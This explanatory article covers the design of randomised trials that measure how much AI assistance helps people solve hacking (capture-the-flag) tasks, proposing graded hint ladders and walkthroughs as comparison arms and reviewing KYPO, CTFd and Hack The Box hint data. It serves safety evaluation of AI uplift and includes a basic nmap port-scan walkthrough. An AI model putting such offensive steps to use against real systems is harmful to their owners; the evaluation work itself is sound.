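# Graded hints and official walkthroughs as comparison treatments in hacking trials of AI assistance

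## What hint ladders are and why a trial might compare AI with them

A hint ladder is an ordered set of prepared hints for one hacking exercise. The hints start vague and become more explicit, and the last is a walkthrough, the task author's complete step-by-step solution. Training platforms offer these hints so that beginners who get stuck can carry on. Researchers could also use them to study how much an AI system helps people with hacking. Trials of this kind usually give the AI to one group and nothing to another, then compare how many tasks each group solves. If a third group worked from prepared hints, researchers could compare the AI with a form of help that people already understand and report, for example, that access to the AI helped about as much as the second hint.

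The exercises are mostly capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. A player receives a file, or the address of a machine in a closed environment, and has to find a secret string, called the flag. The player submits the flag to a website that checks it immediately. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang, 2020) describes competitions in which teams work on several such tasks for hours or days with very little instruction, because finding an approach is part of the game. Afterwards, the organisers or competitors publish walkthroughs of the tasks, called write-ups.

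A training range gives each learner a whole emulated network to attack or defend. The main example here is KYPO, from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. *Visual Feedback for Players of Multi-Level Capture the Flag Games* (Ošlejšek, Rusňák and colleagues, 2019) describes a usability study that used one KYPO game. In that game, the trainee starts with a single virtual machine and has to reach a fictional trading company's confidential records by completing four levels in order.

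Uplift is the difference that access to AI makes to what people achieve, compared with a stated alternative. The usual way to measure it is a randomised trial, a method from medicine that researchers, including some at RAND, have applied to hacking. The researchers recruit one pool of people and assign them at random to groups, or arms. One arm gets the treatment, here the AI, and a control arm shows what would have happened without it. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E10 on choosing a control arm, recommends random assignment because it avoids systematic differences between the arms, including differences nobody thought to measure.

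Drug trials usually also conceal which treatment each participant gets. A trial of AI can hardly do this, since participants know whether they have a chatbot. Where concealment is impractical, the FDA accepts open trials if the outcome is objective and unlikely to change because participants know their group. The first condition is easy to meet because a flag is either right or wrong. The second is harder to meet because participants who know that others have AI may give up sooner.

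Most AI trials would use an unassisted control, a group with no AI and no prepared hints. "Unassisted" always needs qualifying, because people who are allowed to search the internet already have a good deal of help.

### A ladder for a port scan

A port is a numbered channel on which a computer accepts connections. Web servers usually listen on port 80. Finding open ports is one of the first skills that beginners in security learn, and one level of the game in Ošlejšek and colleagues asks trainees to do this. Beside the task, the trainee sees the titles of two hints, "What tool to use" and "How to use the tool". Opening the first deducts 2 of the level's 8 points and reveals the text "Use nmap", which refers to a free scanning program. After the hints, there is also a full solution, but opening it leaves the trainee with no points for the level.

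The table sets out a complete ladder of this form. The wording of levels 2 and 3 is illustrative, as are the port numbers.

| Hint level | What the participant reads |
|---|---|
| 0: bare task | Scan the server. The flag is the number of the highest open port. |
| 1: which tool to use | Use nmap. |
| 2: how to use it | Type `nmap` and then the name of the machine. By default nmap tries only the thousand most common ports. Add `-p-` to make it try them all. |
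| 3: full solution | Open a terminal and type `nmap -p- server`. The output lists ports 22, 80 and 41000 as open. Enter 41000. |

Each level includes those below it, so a person at level 2 also knows which tool to use. How much a level helps depends on what the person already knows. Someone who has used nmap before gains nothing from level 1. A complete beginner may also gain little from it, because the plain command would miss port 41000 and the beginner would submit 80, which is wrong. The beginner would need level 2 to get the right answer.

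Level 3 gives away the flag, so a participant could finish the task without scanning anything. Some platforms can prevent this by giving each person a different flag. OffSec, a security training company, generates new flags whenever a learner starts a machine, and instructors on the KYPO Cyber Range Platform can switch on what its *Linear Training Definition* calls variant answers. A walkthrough can then describe the steps but not give the flag, so the participant still has to carry them out.

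Another author might divide the same help differently. Masaryk University publishes a demonstration training for KYPO with a very similar level, in which the learner looks for the port of a remote-login service. It has one hint, and taking it loses the learner 20 points. The hint names nmap and refers the learner to the program's help page or the internet for how to use it. This is slightly more help than "Use nmap" and much less than the command itself. "Hint level 1" therefore has a meaning only within a particular ladder, so a trial would have to publish the text of the ladder it used.

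A researcher also cannot judge the strength of a hint from its point penalty. *Challenges Arising from Prerequisite Testing in Cybersecurity Games* (Švábenský and Vykopal, 2018) lists the penalties in two KYPO games, each worth 100 points in total. The first game has 13 hints across six levels, with penalties of 1 to 5 points each. The second has 12 hints across four levels, with penalties of 0 to 10 points. In one of its levels, the first two hints carry penalties of 5 and 10 points, while the last two are free. Either those penalties were not based on how explicit the hints are, or the hints help with different steps of the level and so do not form a ladder.

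### The help that platforms offer today

According to the KYPO Cyber Range Platform website, work on KYPO began in 2013, the university released it as open-source software in 2020, and active development has since ended. The website describes its successor, the CyberRangeCZ Platform, as compatible. KYPO's documentation is still public, including *Linear Training Run*, which gives the rules for trainees. When a trainee asks for a hint, a window shows the hint's name and how many points it will deduct, and the trainee then confirms or backs out. Revealing the solution forfeits all the points available for the level.

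CTFd is software for running CTF events. According to CTFd's *Free or paid hints that users can unlock*, hints are either free or deduct points from the player's score, so someone with 300 points who opens a 50-point hint drops to 250. Scores cannot go below zero, so a player who has solved nothing cannot unlock a hint that deducts points, although that player probably needs one most. CTFd suggests starting with a giveaway challenge so that everyone has some points. Version 3.8.0 added published solutions, hint titles that players can see before unlocking, and a timestamp for every unlock, including those of free hints. Since CTFd's *3.8.1* (2025), organisers can also restrict a solution to players who have already solved the challenge, which lets players study the walkthrough afterwards but not use it to solve the task.

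Hack The Box, a commercial platform, offers the most help on its retired practice machines. Machines start out as active, with points for whoever breaks in, and later retire. Retired machines earn players no points but come with official and user-submitted material. They can also have a Guided Mode, which splits the attack into a series of questions. Each answer unlocks the next question, and there are hints for players who get stuck. The official walkthrough and a video, where they exist, are under a separate tab. At launch, Guided Mode was available on more than 80 machines, all of them easy.

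Guided Mode's questions take the user through the steps of a long task, while each level of the port-scan ladder in the table gives more help with the same step. A trial could use either, but a result on one would not apply directly to the other.

Nearly all this help is on demand. Learners decide whether to open it, and most platforms deduct points when they do. OffSec does this too, offering up to three hints per machine and showing the deduction for each beforehand. Hack The Box's *Guide your team effectively with CTF hints* describes an exception, a tool that lets event organisers switch on hints for particular challenges when players are stuck. A trial would need assigned hints, where the experimenter picks the level and everyone in the group gets it whether or not they would have asked.

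Hint titles complicate trials. Vykopal and colleagues advise instructors to label each hint with something like "what tool to use", so that students do not open one that repeats what they already know. This is sensible in a classroom, but a beginner can learn from the label that a ready-made tool exists, so participants at level 0 in a trial should not see it.

### What a hint arm adds

Suppose that people with AI solve 58% of the tasks in a trial and the unassisted control group solves 40%. The AI has raised the share solved by 18 percentage points, but that figure doesn't show how much help the AI gave. It may have only named the right tool, or it may have come close to handing over solutions. The figure is also hard to compare across different sets of tasks. An 18-point gain could come from naming a single program, if that name is all people lack, or from a full walkthrough, if the time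 limit is very tight.

A hint arm is a trial group that receives a fixed level of hints instead of AI. If the same trial had three hint arms, which solved 47% of the tasks at level 1, 59% at level 2 and 93% at level 3, then the AI group, at 58%, would have done about as well as the level 2 group. The hint-equivalent level is the level at which people without AI would do as well as people with it, on a stated outcome and task. Estimating it with a proper margin of error takes more than comparing these percentages. Readers can look up the level 2 hints to see what the result means in practice. The AI group also solved far fewer tasks than the group given walkthroughs at level 3.

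Some drug trials use a closely related design. The FDA notes that a trial may include several doses of a new drug and several doses of an established one to find their relative potency. In a hacking trial, the hint levels would correspond to the doses of the established drug. The comparison is loose because hint levels have only an order, whereas 20 milligrams is twice 10 milligrams. The step from level 2 to level 3 may be far larger than the step from level 1 to level 2, as it is in the invented figures above.

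A hint arm can serve as a yardstick and also as a positive control, a group whose help the researchers expect to work. A positive control shows whether the trial could have detected an effect. This property is called assay sensitivity, which the FDA defines as the "ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". When a treatment fails to beat the control in a two-arm trial, researchers cannot tell from the result whether the treatment did not work or the trial was incapable of showing that it did.

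A trial can be unable to detect a real effect for many reasons, and several on the FDA's list have an obvious counterpart in hacking trials. Participants may barely use the AI they were given, just as patients may not take their drug. Members of the control group may consult a chatbot of their own, as patients may take other medicines. Participants may also solve every task unaided, which leaves no room for improvement, as when patients recover without treatment. Hacking trials are also prone to the opposite problem, a floor effect, in which the tasks are so hard that almost nobody in any group solves them.

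A hint group helps interpret a trial in which the AI group and the control group both solve 10% of the tasks. If the hint group solves 45%, people could have solved more of the tasks with suitable help, and the AI did not provide it. If the hint group also solves 10%, the trial provides very little evidence about the AI. The FDA recommends the same design for drug trials, with one group given a placebo, one a known active treatment and one the new drug.

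This matters most when somebody wants to take reassurance from a null result, for example that a model gives would-be attackers no meaningful help. The FDA warns of an equivalent problem with side effects. Similar rates of a side effect on a drug and on placebo do not show that the drug is harmless, unless the study could have detected the harm. The FDA therefore advises that such a study should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause the side effect. Anyone hoping for a null result also has less incentive to run an uplift trial carefully, because most mistakes make the arms look more alike and so make the trial more likely to conclude that the AI made no difference.

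If the AI group clearly beats the control group, the trial no longer needs the hint arm as a positive control, because the result already shows that the trial could detect a difference. If the hint arm failed to beat the control group in the same trial, that would suggest the hints were bad.

How much a positive control proves depends on the level of help it gives. If a walkthrough arm outperforms the control arm, the trial could detect a very large effect, though if the walkthrough includes the flag, the result may show only that people can copy a string. The trial could still have missed an AI benefit the size of a level 1 hint's. A level 1 or level 2 arm is a stricter test, but if it shows no effect, the researchers can't tell whether the trial was too insensitive or the hint was useless to those participants.

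## What platform logs show when learners choose their own hints

Training platforms already record how people use hints. When a trainee on KYPO opens a hint, displays the solution, submits a wrong flag or skips a level, the platform stores the event with the time and an anonymous player number. Researchers can't use these records in place of hint arms to measure how much each hint level helps, mainly because people who open hints differ from people who don't. The records are still useful for planning a trial. For instance, they show that people often fail to finish a task even with the walkthrough, and that a small penalty stops some people from asking for help.

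### What happens after learners open a hint

Vykopal and Barták (2016), in *On the design of security games*, studied a new hint system for KYPO. They had learned from an earlier prototype game, played by some 260 people, that players hesitated to open hints because they were unsure whether the hints would help. The new system gave each hint a title, let players open hints in any order and added a step-by-step solution to every level. A group of 21 students, IT staff, researchers and experts from several European countries then played a new game that used this system.

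The players completed 77% of the levels on which they took at least one hint. This doesn't show that the hints helped, because some players would have completed the level anyway. Vykopal and Barták also asked the players after each level whether the hints had been useful. The answers did not match the logs, even after a second check, and the researchers concluded that they neither confirmed nor disproved a benefit. The players' ratings of difficulty and duration did match the logs. Researchers running a trial should therefore be wary of asking participants how much a hint helped, even if they can trust participants' ratings of how hard a task was.

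The result for solutions matters more for a hint ladder. After displaying a solution, players in this game submitted the flag 17 times and skipped the level 11 times, a completion rate of 61%. A trial designer would probably assume that nearly everyone succeeds with a walkthrough, as 93% did in the invented trial earlier. If the game's 28 cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 42% to 76%. They came from at most 21 people, so the true uncertainty is greater.

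Participants who received a walkthrough at the start, and had a reason to finish, would probably do better than 61%. Vykopal and Barták suggest that some players in the game were frustrated and just wanted to reach the next level. If the 2016 game already had KYPO's current penalty for displaying a solution, a player who had read one gained no points by carrying it out. The players who opened solutions were also probably the ones having the most trouble. Even so, a trial should measure how its walkthrough arm performs rather than assume it reaches 100%.

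Software bugs can also distort what the logs show. Macak, Oslejsek and Buhnova (2022), in *Process Mining Analysis of Puzzle-Based Cybersecurity Training*, reconstructed trainees' paths through KYPO games from their logs. In one task, all three trainees took two hints, and two of them then gave up and displayed the solution. The paths also revealed a bug that returned trainees to the solution page, instead of the next task, when they submitted the correct flag after displaying a solution. There is no sign that this bug existed in 2016, but anyone counting what people do after opening a walkthrough would need to check for similar bugs.

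Later KYPO data show that opening solutions is common. *Detecting Unsuccessful Students in Cybersecurity Exercises in Two Different Learning Environments* (Švábenský, Tkáčik and colleagues, 2024) analysed 244 participants in 12 exercises between 2020 and 2022. On average, they displayed the solution for a quarter of their tasks. About 37% displayed one during the first half of the exercise, and 28% did so on two tasks in a row. The quickest displayed a solution two seconds after starting a task, too soon for it to have been a last resort.

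Most hints were free in the Singapore course that Vykopal and colleagues studied. The course set two homework assignments as CTF games on CTFd, each open for more than three weeks, and 37 of the 120 enrolled students agreed to take part in the research. For every hint that students used more than ten times, the researchers measured how long students took to solve the challenge after opening the hint. The median times ranged from one minute, in a practice challenge that taught students how to open hints, to more than a day. The median was below an hour in only 7 of 19 challenges.

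These times are a poor measure of how much the hints helped. A student could read a hint in the evening, go to bed and solve the challenge in twenty minutes the next day. The version of CTFd in use did not log when a student opened a challenge, so the researchers could not easily tell how long anyone spent on it. Some students also had help that did not appear in the hint records. Three admitted to using flags that classmates had shared, and six solved challenges without downloading the required files.

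The long deadline also hid any effect of the hints on the number of challenges solved. The median student got full marks on both assignments, excluding bonus challenges. If a trial gave people three weeks for tasks like these, participants in each arm would probably solve a similar number, whichever hints they had.

Sixteen students rated the hints in a survey after the games. Three found them much or very much useful, eight moderately useful, four slightly useful and one not useful. The hints seem to have worked best on easy challenges, where they could be direct. Vykopal and colleagues advise instructors to have teaching assistants or colleagues test hints before a game and to keep spare hints ready for challenges that students still can't solve. They also suggest that platforms offer a hint after a learner has spent some time on a challenge, because some students avoided hints that would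 have sped them up.

Researchers have since published more detailed hint logs, but for programming courses. *Plan More, Debug Less* (2025) measured the time from each hint to the student's next request or submission, excluding gaps over an hour because the student might have taken a break. More than half of the hints students requested were about debugging (411), compared with 258 about planning a program and 56 about improving a working one. If people behave similarly in hacking tasks, prepared hints will leave out much of the help they want, because a hint writer cannot foresee every mistake. An AI assistant can respond to the error message on the person's screen.

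*Understanding Student Interaction with AI-Powered Next-Step Hints* (2025) analyses the logs of a system that gave students hints as text and as code. Students had to accept or cancel each code hint, so the logs recorded their decisions. For text hints, the logs showed only that the hint had appeared on the screen, and the researchers assumed that most of these cases were positive. Hints on KYPO are also usually text. A log entry showing that a player took a hint does not mean that the player read, understood or followed it.

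### Penalties and refusal

Some learners avoid help because they lose points for using it, even when the points are worthless. *Gathering Insights from Teenagers' Hacking Experience with Authentic Cybersecurity Tools* (Švábenský and Vykopal, 2018) describes a workshop in which 28 volunteers aged 13 to 15 spent 90 minutes on a KYPO game. The four-level game was meant for undergraduates and professionals, and half of the teenagers had never used Linux.

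Three of the 28 players took a hint within ten seconds of starting, before they could have read the task. But only seven ever displayed a solution. Others refused to display one, or even to take many hints, because they would lose points, although there was no competition and the score had practically no significance. Švábenský and Vykopal recommend removing the penalties when a game is not part of a competition.

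This reluctance would distort a trial that used on-demand hints. One participant might open a hint while another, equally stuck, went without it to avoid losing points. The hint arm's result would then depend partly on how willing people were to ask, and would understate how much the hints could help. The comparison would also favour the AI if participants in the AI arm could ask a chatbot anything without losing points.

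The workshop's logs also leave out much of the help players received. Three facilitators walked around the room helping individuals, and they knew from earlier sessions where people usually went wrong. A player with no logged hints may have had a lot of help from a facilitator.

Hint penalties vary widely even between games on the same platform. In the two 100-point KYPO games that Švábenský and Vykopal used in their study of prerequisite tests, the penalties were almost twice as large in the second game as in the first.

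| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 6 | 4 |
| Hints | 13 | 12 |
| Cost of opening every hint | 34 points | 60 points |
| Average cost per hint | 2.6 points | 5 points |
| Score for finishing every level with every hint | 66 | 40 |
| Level where hints cost the largest share of the points | Level 1: 4 of 8 | Level 4: 25 of 35 |

Players who cared about the score had much more reason to avoid hints in the second game, so taking fewer hints there would not show that players needed less help.

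Penalties that are too low cause a different problem, because trainees may take all the hints immediately without trying the level themselves. Dočkalová Burská, Rusňák and Ošlejšek (2021) warn of this in *Data-driven insight into the puzzle-based cybersecurity training*, for which they interviewed people who teach with KYPO and built a tool for examining session logs. When tutors and students tried the tool on real sessions, they found trainees who had taken every hint shortly after entering a new level. A researcher cannot learn from these trainees what the first hint contributed.

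Vykopal and Barták found that players in the 2016 study, who could open hints in any order, opened them out of order in 28% of cases. Someone who opens the second hint without the first has received only part of hint level 2, which includes both.

### Why comparing hint takers with other learners misleads

Suppose that 100 learners attempt a task for which one hint is available. The figures are invented.

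| | Strong learners | Weak learners |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 60 | 40 |
| Solve the task without the hint | 90% | 20% |
| Solve the task with the hint | 95% | 50% |
| Take the hint | 10% (6 people) | 90% (36 people) |

The hint helps both groups, but 36 of the 42 people who take it are weak learners. On average, 5.7 of the 6 strong takers and 18 of the 36 weak takers solve the task, a combined success rate of 56%. Among the 58 people who do not take the hint, 48.6 of the 54 strong learners and 0.8 of the 4 weak ones solve it, a combined rate of 85%. Someone who saw only the combined rates might conclude that the hint lowered success by 29 percentage points.

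If nobody had the hint, 62 of the 100 learners would solve the task, and if everybody had it, 77 would, a gain of 15 percentage points. The gain is larger among the learners who chose the hint, only 30% of whom would have solved the task without it.

If the researcher knew which players were strong and which were weak, they could compare takers with non-takers inside each group, which gives the correct gains of 5 and 30 points. Real logs do not label players by skill, and skill is hard to measure quickly. Švábenský and Vykopal gave players a short quiz before each of the two games in the table of hint costs. In the first game, the quiz score accounted for 17% of the variation in game scores, or 31% when the players also rated how sure they were of each answer. The players' assessments of their own skill did not predict their scores reliably. The quiz for the second game, where most players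 got most of the questions right, did not predict scores reliably either. Adjusting for a quiz like this would still leave most of the differences between players unexplained.

Even a perfect measure of general skill would not make hint takers and non-takers comparable. The invented case assumes that they are otherwise alike within each group, but a strong learner often opens a hint because this particular task is going badly, while equally strong learners who see the answer at once never need one. Without hints, the takers would therefore have been less likely to solve the task than the non-takers in the same group.

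The bias can also run the other way, because people who give up without asking for help count as non-takers who failed, which makes hints look better than they are. People who take a hint just before leaving have the opposite effect, since a simple count treats them as people whom hints failed to help. Švábenský and Vykopal describe two such players. One had answered every quiz question correctly, but on the second level he entered five wrong flags, took a hint and quit, all in under six minutes. The other finished three levels quickly, took both hints for the fourth shortly before its time limit and then left. He had mistakenly thought that the game would end when the time ran out.

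Random assignment avoids these problems because chance, and not a person's difficulty with the task, decides who gets the hint.

### How logs can show that someone is stuck

Logs would be more informative if they showed when a learner became stuck. Researchers could then compare stuck learners who took a hint with those who did not, or a platform could offer the hint at that moment. No platform records being stuck as an event, so researchers infer it from time spent, wrong flags and periods of inactivity, each of which can be misleading.

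Tutors often look for trainees who have far exceeded the expected time for a level. But even the most experienced tutors told Dočkalová Burská and colleagues that they could not reliably predict how long a task would take. People also work at very different speeds. Among the 244 people in the data of Švábenský and colleagues, the average time to complete a task ranged from under four minutes to nearly four hours, with a median of 15 minutes. Slow people are not necessarily stuck. One player in the study of prerequisite tests did badly on the quiz and spent a long time on each level, yet he finished five of the six levels with only two hints and had one of the best scores.

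Wrong flags are easy to count, and in the Singapore course, students who submitted more of them tended to get lower marks in the midterm test, with a correlation of −0.47. But wrong flags are also a normal part of solving these tasks. *Creating a Persistent Competition to Prepare Undergraduate Cybersecurity Students* (Grech, 2026) reports five years of data from a CTFd site at Anderson University in the United States, where 182 students solved challenges 11,633 times in 32,141 attempts, so nearly two thirds of the submissions were wrong. On KYPO, the median person in the data of Švábenský and colleagues submitted only one wrong answer for every two tasks. The same number of wrong flags could therefore be a warning sign on one platform but mean very little on another.

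Guessing and confusion about the format add to the count of wrong flags. The highest scorer in the teenagers' workshop submitted 14 wrong flags within three minutes on the last level. At the start of the same game, nine players typed their virtual machine's login details into the flag box. They needed an explanation of the website, and a hint about port scanning would not have helped them.

Inactivity is the hardest sign to interpret. A person who types nothing for several minutes may be stuck, reading documentation, talking to an instructor or taking a break. Švábenský and colleagues kept inactive students in their data because they considered any cut-off arbitrary. Recent classroom systems use cut-offs anyway. *VTutor for High-Impact Tutoring at Scale* (2025) describes a system that alerts a human tutor when a student has not interacted with the software for a set time, such as 120 seconds.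 *ClassAid* (2026), a system for programming classes, triggers immediate help after more than 60 seconds of stagnation.

A 60-second limit on the time between typed commands would not suit hacking exercises. For half of the people in the KYPO data, the average gap between commands was a minute or more, so people would often exceed the limit during ordinary work.

Learners can also be very active and still be stuck. *To Gamify or Not?* (Malone, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a security course with 49 students, many of whom pursued extremely complicated approaches and insisted they were on the right track. Instructors gave more direct hints to those who came to office hours and steered them away from the wrong path. The log of a student stuck in this way could contain a steady stream of commands and no request for help.

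Švábenský and colleagues trained eight kinds of statistical model to identify unsuccessful students from combinations of features such as the number of commands, the gaps between them, wrong answers and time per task. In KYPO, they counted students as unsuccessful if they had displayed the solution for more than half the tasks or had not submitted all the correct answers. The best model, a decision tree, identified 87% of the unsuccessful students and 90% of the successful ones. The models did only slightly worse with half of each log, which suggests that they could work during an exercise.

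The KYPO figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the models' input included how often each student had displayed solutions, which was also part of the definition of failure. The researchers also tested the method on EDURange, a separate training platform that has no solutions to display. The decision tree identified 90% of the unsuccessful students there but only 74% of the successful ones, so using it to decide who gets help would have meant offering help to about a quarter of the students who were going to succeed without it. Only 14 of the 69 EDURange students were unsuccessful, so the 90% is a rough estimate.

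## Field studies in which the platform assigns the help

In KYPO's adaptive trainings, the platform sets how much help each learner starts with. This avoids the bias that arises when learners choose their own hints. However, the amount of help depends on how well the learner is doing, so the results don't show how much each level of help adds.

Seda, Vykopal and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcing Cybersecurity Hands-on Training With Adaptive Learning*, developed the adaptive format because many learners failed KYPO's ordinary trainings. They analysed 12 sessions from 2019 and 2020, in which 95 learners worked through trainings of three to six phases (stages). Of these learners, 45 (47%) completed every phase without displaying a solution. The share ranged from none of the learners in two sessions to all of them in two others. Learners could open hints on demand, but some lacked the necessary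 skills and others wanted to finish without help.

### How the platform chooses a variant

In each phase of an adaptive training, trainees practise one skill, and the task has several variants. T1 is the task without help. In Junior Hacker, the first training the researchers tested, T2 adds one or two hints, and T3 adds all the hints and the step-by-step solution. The platform therefore assigns one of three levels of help in each phase. Junior Hacker's five phases cover basic Linux commands, port scanning, logging in to a remote machine, copying files to it and cracking an encrypted ZIP archive.

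The help in T2 varies by phase. *Designing Adaptive Cybersecurity Hands-on Training* (Seda, Vykopal and colleagues, 2022) lists hint 1 in the first two phases, hints 1 and 2 in the third, hints 2 and 3 in the fourth and only hint 2 in the fifth. A trial reporting one result for "level 2" across several tasks would need more uniform levels.

A formula, which the researchers call the tutor model, selects the variant. It uses five inputs, each either 1 or 0.

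| Input | Equals 1 if the learner |
|---|---|
| p | passed the pretest questions linked to the phase |
| k | used the expected commands, without exceeding a limit |
| a | submitted the expected answers, without too many wrong ones |
| t | finished the phase within the expected time |
| s | did not display the solution |

The instructor gives each input a weight, which can be zero, and sets new weights for every phase. The learner's performance score, f, is the weighted share of checks passed:

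f = Σ[wₚp + s(wₖk + wₐa + wₜt + wₛ)] / Σ(wₚ + wₖ + wₐ + wₜ + wₛ)

The sums run over all phases up to the one the learner is entering. Because s multiplies the terms in the inner brackets, a learner who displays a solution loses all credit for commands, answers and time in that phase. If the new phase has n variants, the learner gets the one numbered trunc(n(1 − f)) + 1, where trunc drops the fractional part. When f is 0, the formula gives n + 1, but there are only n variants, so the learner gets variant n.

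Four inputs have a weight of 1 when a learner enters phase 2 of Junior Hacker: the pretest item on port scanning, and the commands, time and solution checks from phase 1. A learner who fails the pretest item and exceeds the time limit but passes the other two checks scores f = (0 + 1 × (1 + 0 + 1)) / 4 = 0.5. With three variants, n(1 − f) is 1.5, which rounds down to 1, so the learner gets T2. If the same learner had also displayed the solution in phase 1, the multiplier s would be 0, which would remove the credit for commands and lower the score to 0, and the learner would get T3.

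With these weights, a learner can fail the pretest item, the commands check or the time check and still get the bare task. But anyone who displayed the solution in phase 1 gets T3 in phase 2, because even a correct pretest answer only raises f to 0.25.

In phase 1, the platform has data only from the pretest, so f is either 0 or 1 and the formula can select only T1 or T3. In the first study, the pretest asked learners to rate their own skills, although such ratings had proved unreliable in earlier KYPO games. A capable learner who underrated their skills could therefore have started with a full walkthrough.

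The instructor's choice of weights also affects which variant a student gets. Seda and colleagues tested this with data from 19 graduate students who had taken Junior Hacker. With the original weights, ten students got T3 in phase 2, eight got T2 and one got the bare task. When the researchers recalculated the assignments without the pretest, the number of students given the bare task in phase 4 rose from 6 to 13. The recalculation kept the students' recorded behaviour fixed, although a student who received a different variant might have worked faster or slower.

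### How many learners finished

In the first study, 24 participants took Junior Hacker remotely in December 2020 and January 2021. KYPO could not yet run the tutor model, so after every phase the researchers entered each learner's data into separate software while the learner waited. Seda and colleagues report that 21 participants (88%) finished without taking a solution. The best performer completed all five bare tasks in 13 minutes. The weakest had T3 in phase 1 and T2 in every later phase, and took 89 minutes. Even with help assigned in advance, 19 of the 24 said in a survey afterwards that they had been stuck at least slightly, although only four chose "much" or "very much".

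The researchers then built the model into the platform and ran more sessions. *Smart Environment for Adaptive Learning of Cybersecurity Skills* (Vykopal, Seda and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 114 learners, including the original 24. Some took a second training, Knowledge Base, which has seven phases with at most two variants each. Variant T2 adds a hint, and no variant includes the solution. In supervised sessions, instructors helped with technical problems but gave no hints.

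| Training | Supervision | Learners | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior Hacker | Yes | 65 | 65 (100%) |
| Knowledge Base | Yes | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| Knowledge Base | No | 28 | 15 (54%) |

The unsupervised training was open to anyone interested for two months. Four of the people who did not finish explained why. One could not find a file mentioned in the task, another could not finish even with the solution, a third only wanted to look at the training, and the fourth was interrupted. Researchers who let people take part from home should expect similar dropouts, some of them unrelated to the help on offer.

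The supervised group were finalists in the Czech national cybersecurity competition, while the unsupervised group came from companies and universities and could start whenever they liked. Because of these differences, the gap between 86% and 54% doesn't measure the effect of supervision.

### Whether being given a solution counts as taking one

The 88% is much higher than the baseline of 47%, but the two percentages measure different things if the researchers did not count T3 as taking a solution. Learners in the ordinary trainings saw a solution only if they asked for it, whereas the adaptive training gave some learners the solution as part of T3.

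Seda, Vykopal and colleagues (2021) evidently did not count being given T3 as taking a solution. KYPO's documentation defines the solution check by whether the trainee "has revealed the solution", which suggests an action by the learner. The team's conference slides show that three learners got T3 in phase 1 and four got it in phase 2. If T3 had counted, at most 20 of the 24 learners could have finished without taking a solution, but the reported figure is 21. The paper also reports that only one learner displayed the solution in phase 1, although three had received it there.

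At least five learners must have received T3, because four received it in phase 2 and the weakest performer received it in phase 1 but not in phase 2. So at most 19 of the 24 (79%) finished without seeing a solution. The true figure is lower if any of the three who displayed a solution never received T3.

The difference is larger among the 65 people who took Junior Hacker. All of them finished, but Vykopal and colleagues report that 26 got T3 in phase 2, so at most 39 (60%) could have finished without seeing a solution. Six learners also displayed the solution in phase 1. The 100% completion rate includes these six, whom the baseline study would have counted as failures.

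The 60% can't be fairly compared with the baseline either, because some learners who received T3 might have solved the bare task if the platform had let them try. A fair comparison would need people who took the same training, all started with the bare task, and were scored by the same rule for success.

It is also unclear which variant some learners received. According to the 2023 study, 23 of the 65 got T2 in phase 1 because they rated their Linux skills as low or non-existent, and the other 42 got T1. But the 65 include the original 24, and according to the slides, three of those 24 got T3 in that phase. The published formula also assigns T3 to a learner who fails the only check. The labels or the settings may have changed between the two reports. To avoid this problem, a trial should log the exact text each participant sees.

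### Why the results do not show how much the help adds

Vykopal and colleagues conclude that their weaker students would probably not have finished on other platforms. The studies did not test this, because no comparable group took the same training without the assigned help. The conclusion is plausible, though, since people who lack basic Linux skills are likely to get stuck on a Linux task without help.

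The baseline can't replace such a group. Completion rates in its 12 sessions, which covered various topics, ranged from 0% to 100% without any adaptive help, so an easy training could have produced the 88% by itself. Junior Hacker teaches basic tools, and the researchers consider it easier than Knowledge Base. The learners were also different people, and those in the adaptive sessions had volunteered because they were interested in security.

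Comparing learners on different variants within the adaptive training doesn't isolate the effect of the help. The platform gives T3 to the learners it rates weakest, so the solution in T3 might have helped them a great deal even if they took longer than learners on T1. Completion rates can't show a difference because everyone finished Junior Hacker.

Researchers often deal with this kind of bias by comparing people with similar records who received different treatment. The tutor model rules this out because it always gives learners with the same inputs the same variant. When learners choose their own hints, at least some people with similar records choose differently.

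The time limit offers a partial way around this. Two learners who enter phase 2 of Junior Hacker having failed only the pretest item are probably about equally skilled if one finished phase 1 ten seconds within the limit and the other ten seconds late. Their scores are 0.75 and 0.5, however, so the first gets T1 and the second gets T2. With enough such pairs, researchers could estimate the effect of T2 for people close to the limit. They would need far more than 65 learners, and the estimate might not apply to anyone much faster or slower.

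Help in one phase also affects how the platform rates the learner for the next. The model scores performance the same way whichever variant the learner had. A learner who follows T3 quickly can pass the checks on commands and time, and also gets credit for not displaying the solution. The platform may then rate this learner as skilled and assign a bare task. Among the 19 graduate students, five who had T3 in phase 1 moved to T2 in phase 2, while eight who had started with the bare task moved to T3. These changes may partly reflect the help the students had just received rather than their skill.

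### What a trial can reuse

The variants would suit a trial well because Seda and colleagues changed only the text of the task. A trial could therefore vary the help and keep everything else the same, including the machines learners work on. The main burden is writing and testing the text, and the researchers warn that more variants mean more work for instructors.

Delivering the variants no longer takes much effort. Instructors who did the calculations by hand sometimes needed a minute or more per learner before each phase, but the platform now does them automatically. A release announced by KYPO (2023) added support for creating adaptive trainings. KYPO's *Adaptive Training Definition* explains how instructors can write variants, set the weights and simulate a trainee to check which variants the weights would produce. Instructors can also copy a whole training, so a researcher could make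 one copy per hint level and keep only the relevant variant in each phase.

The platform also logs enough detail for a trial. In the supervised sessions, 86 learners produced 8,332 recorded commands and 2,312 other actions, such as submitting an answer. The largest of these sessions had 21 learners, so a trial could split hundreds of participants into sessions no larger than the platform has already handled.

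Learners did not know that the training was adaptive. This would help a trial, because participants may give up if they know that others have more help. However, the platform shows learners their path through the variants when they finish, and they can open the text of every variant. A trial would have to hide both until everyone had taken part, or early participants could pass on the solutions.

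The missing step is to assign the variants at random. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a randomised trial that Glas and colleagues have already run on a training range, though not with hint levels. They gave 144 participants from cybersecurity courses at two universities either a company's existing exercise for security analysts or a redesigned version. Those with the redesigned version finished faster and reported a better learning experience, but learned about the same amount as the others. The redesign combined structured feedback, step-by-step support and competition, so the trial could not separate their effects. A trial of KYPO's variants could isolate the effect of the hints, because only the text of the task would differ between groups.

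## Controlled experiments comparing hints, worked solutions and AI tutors

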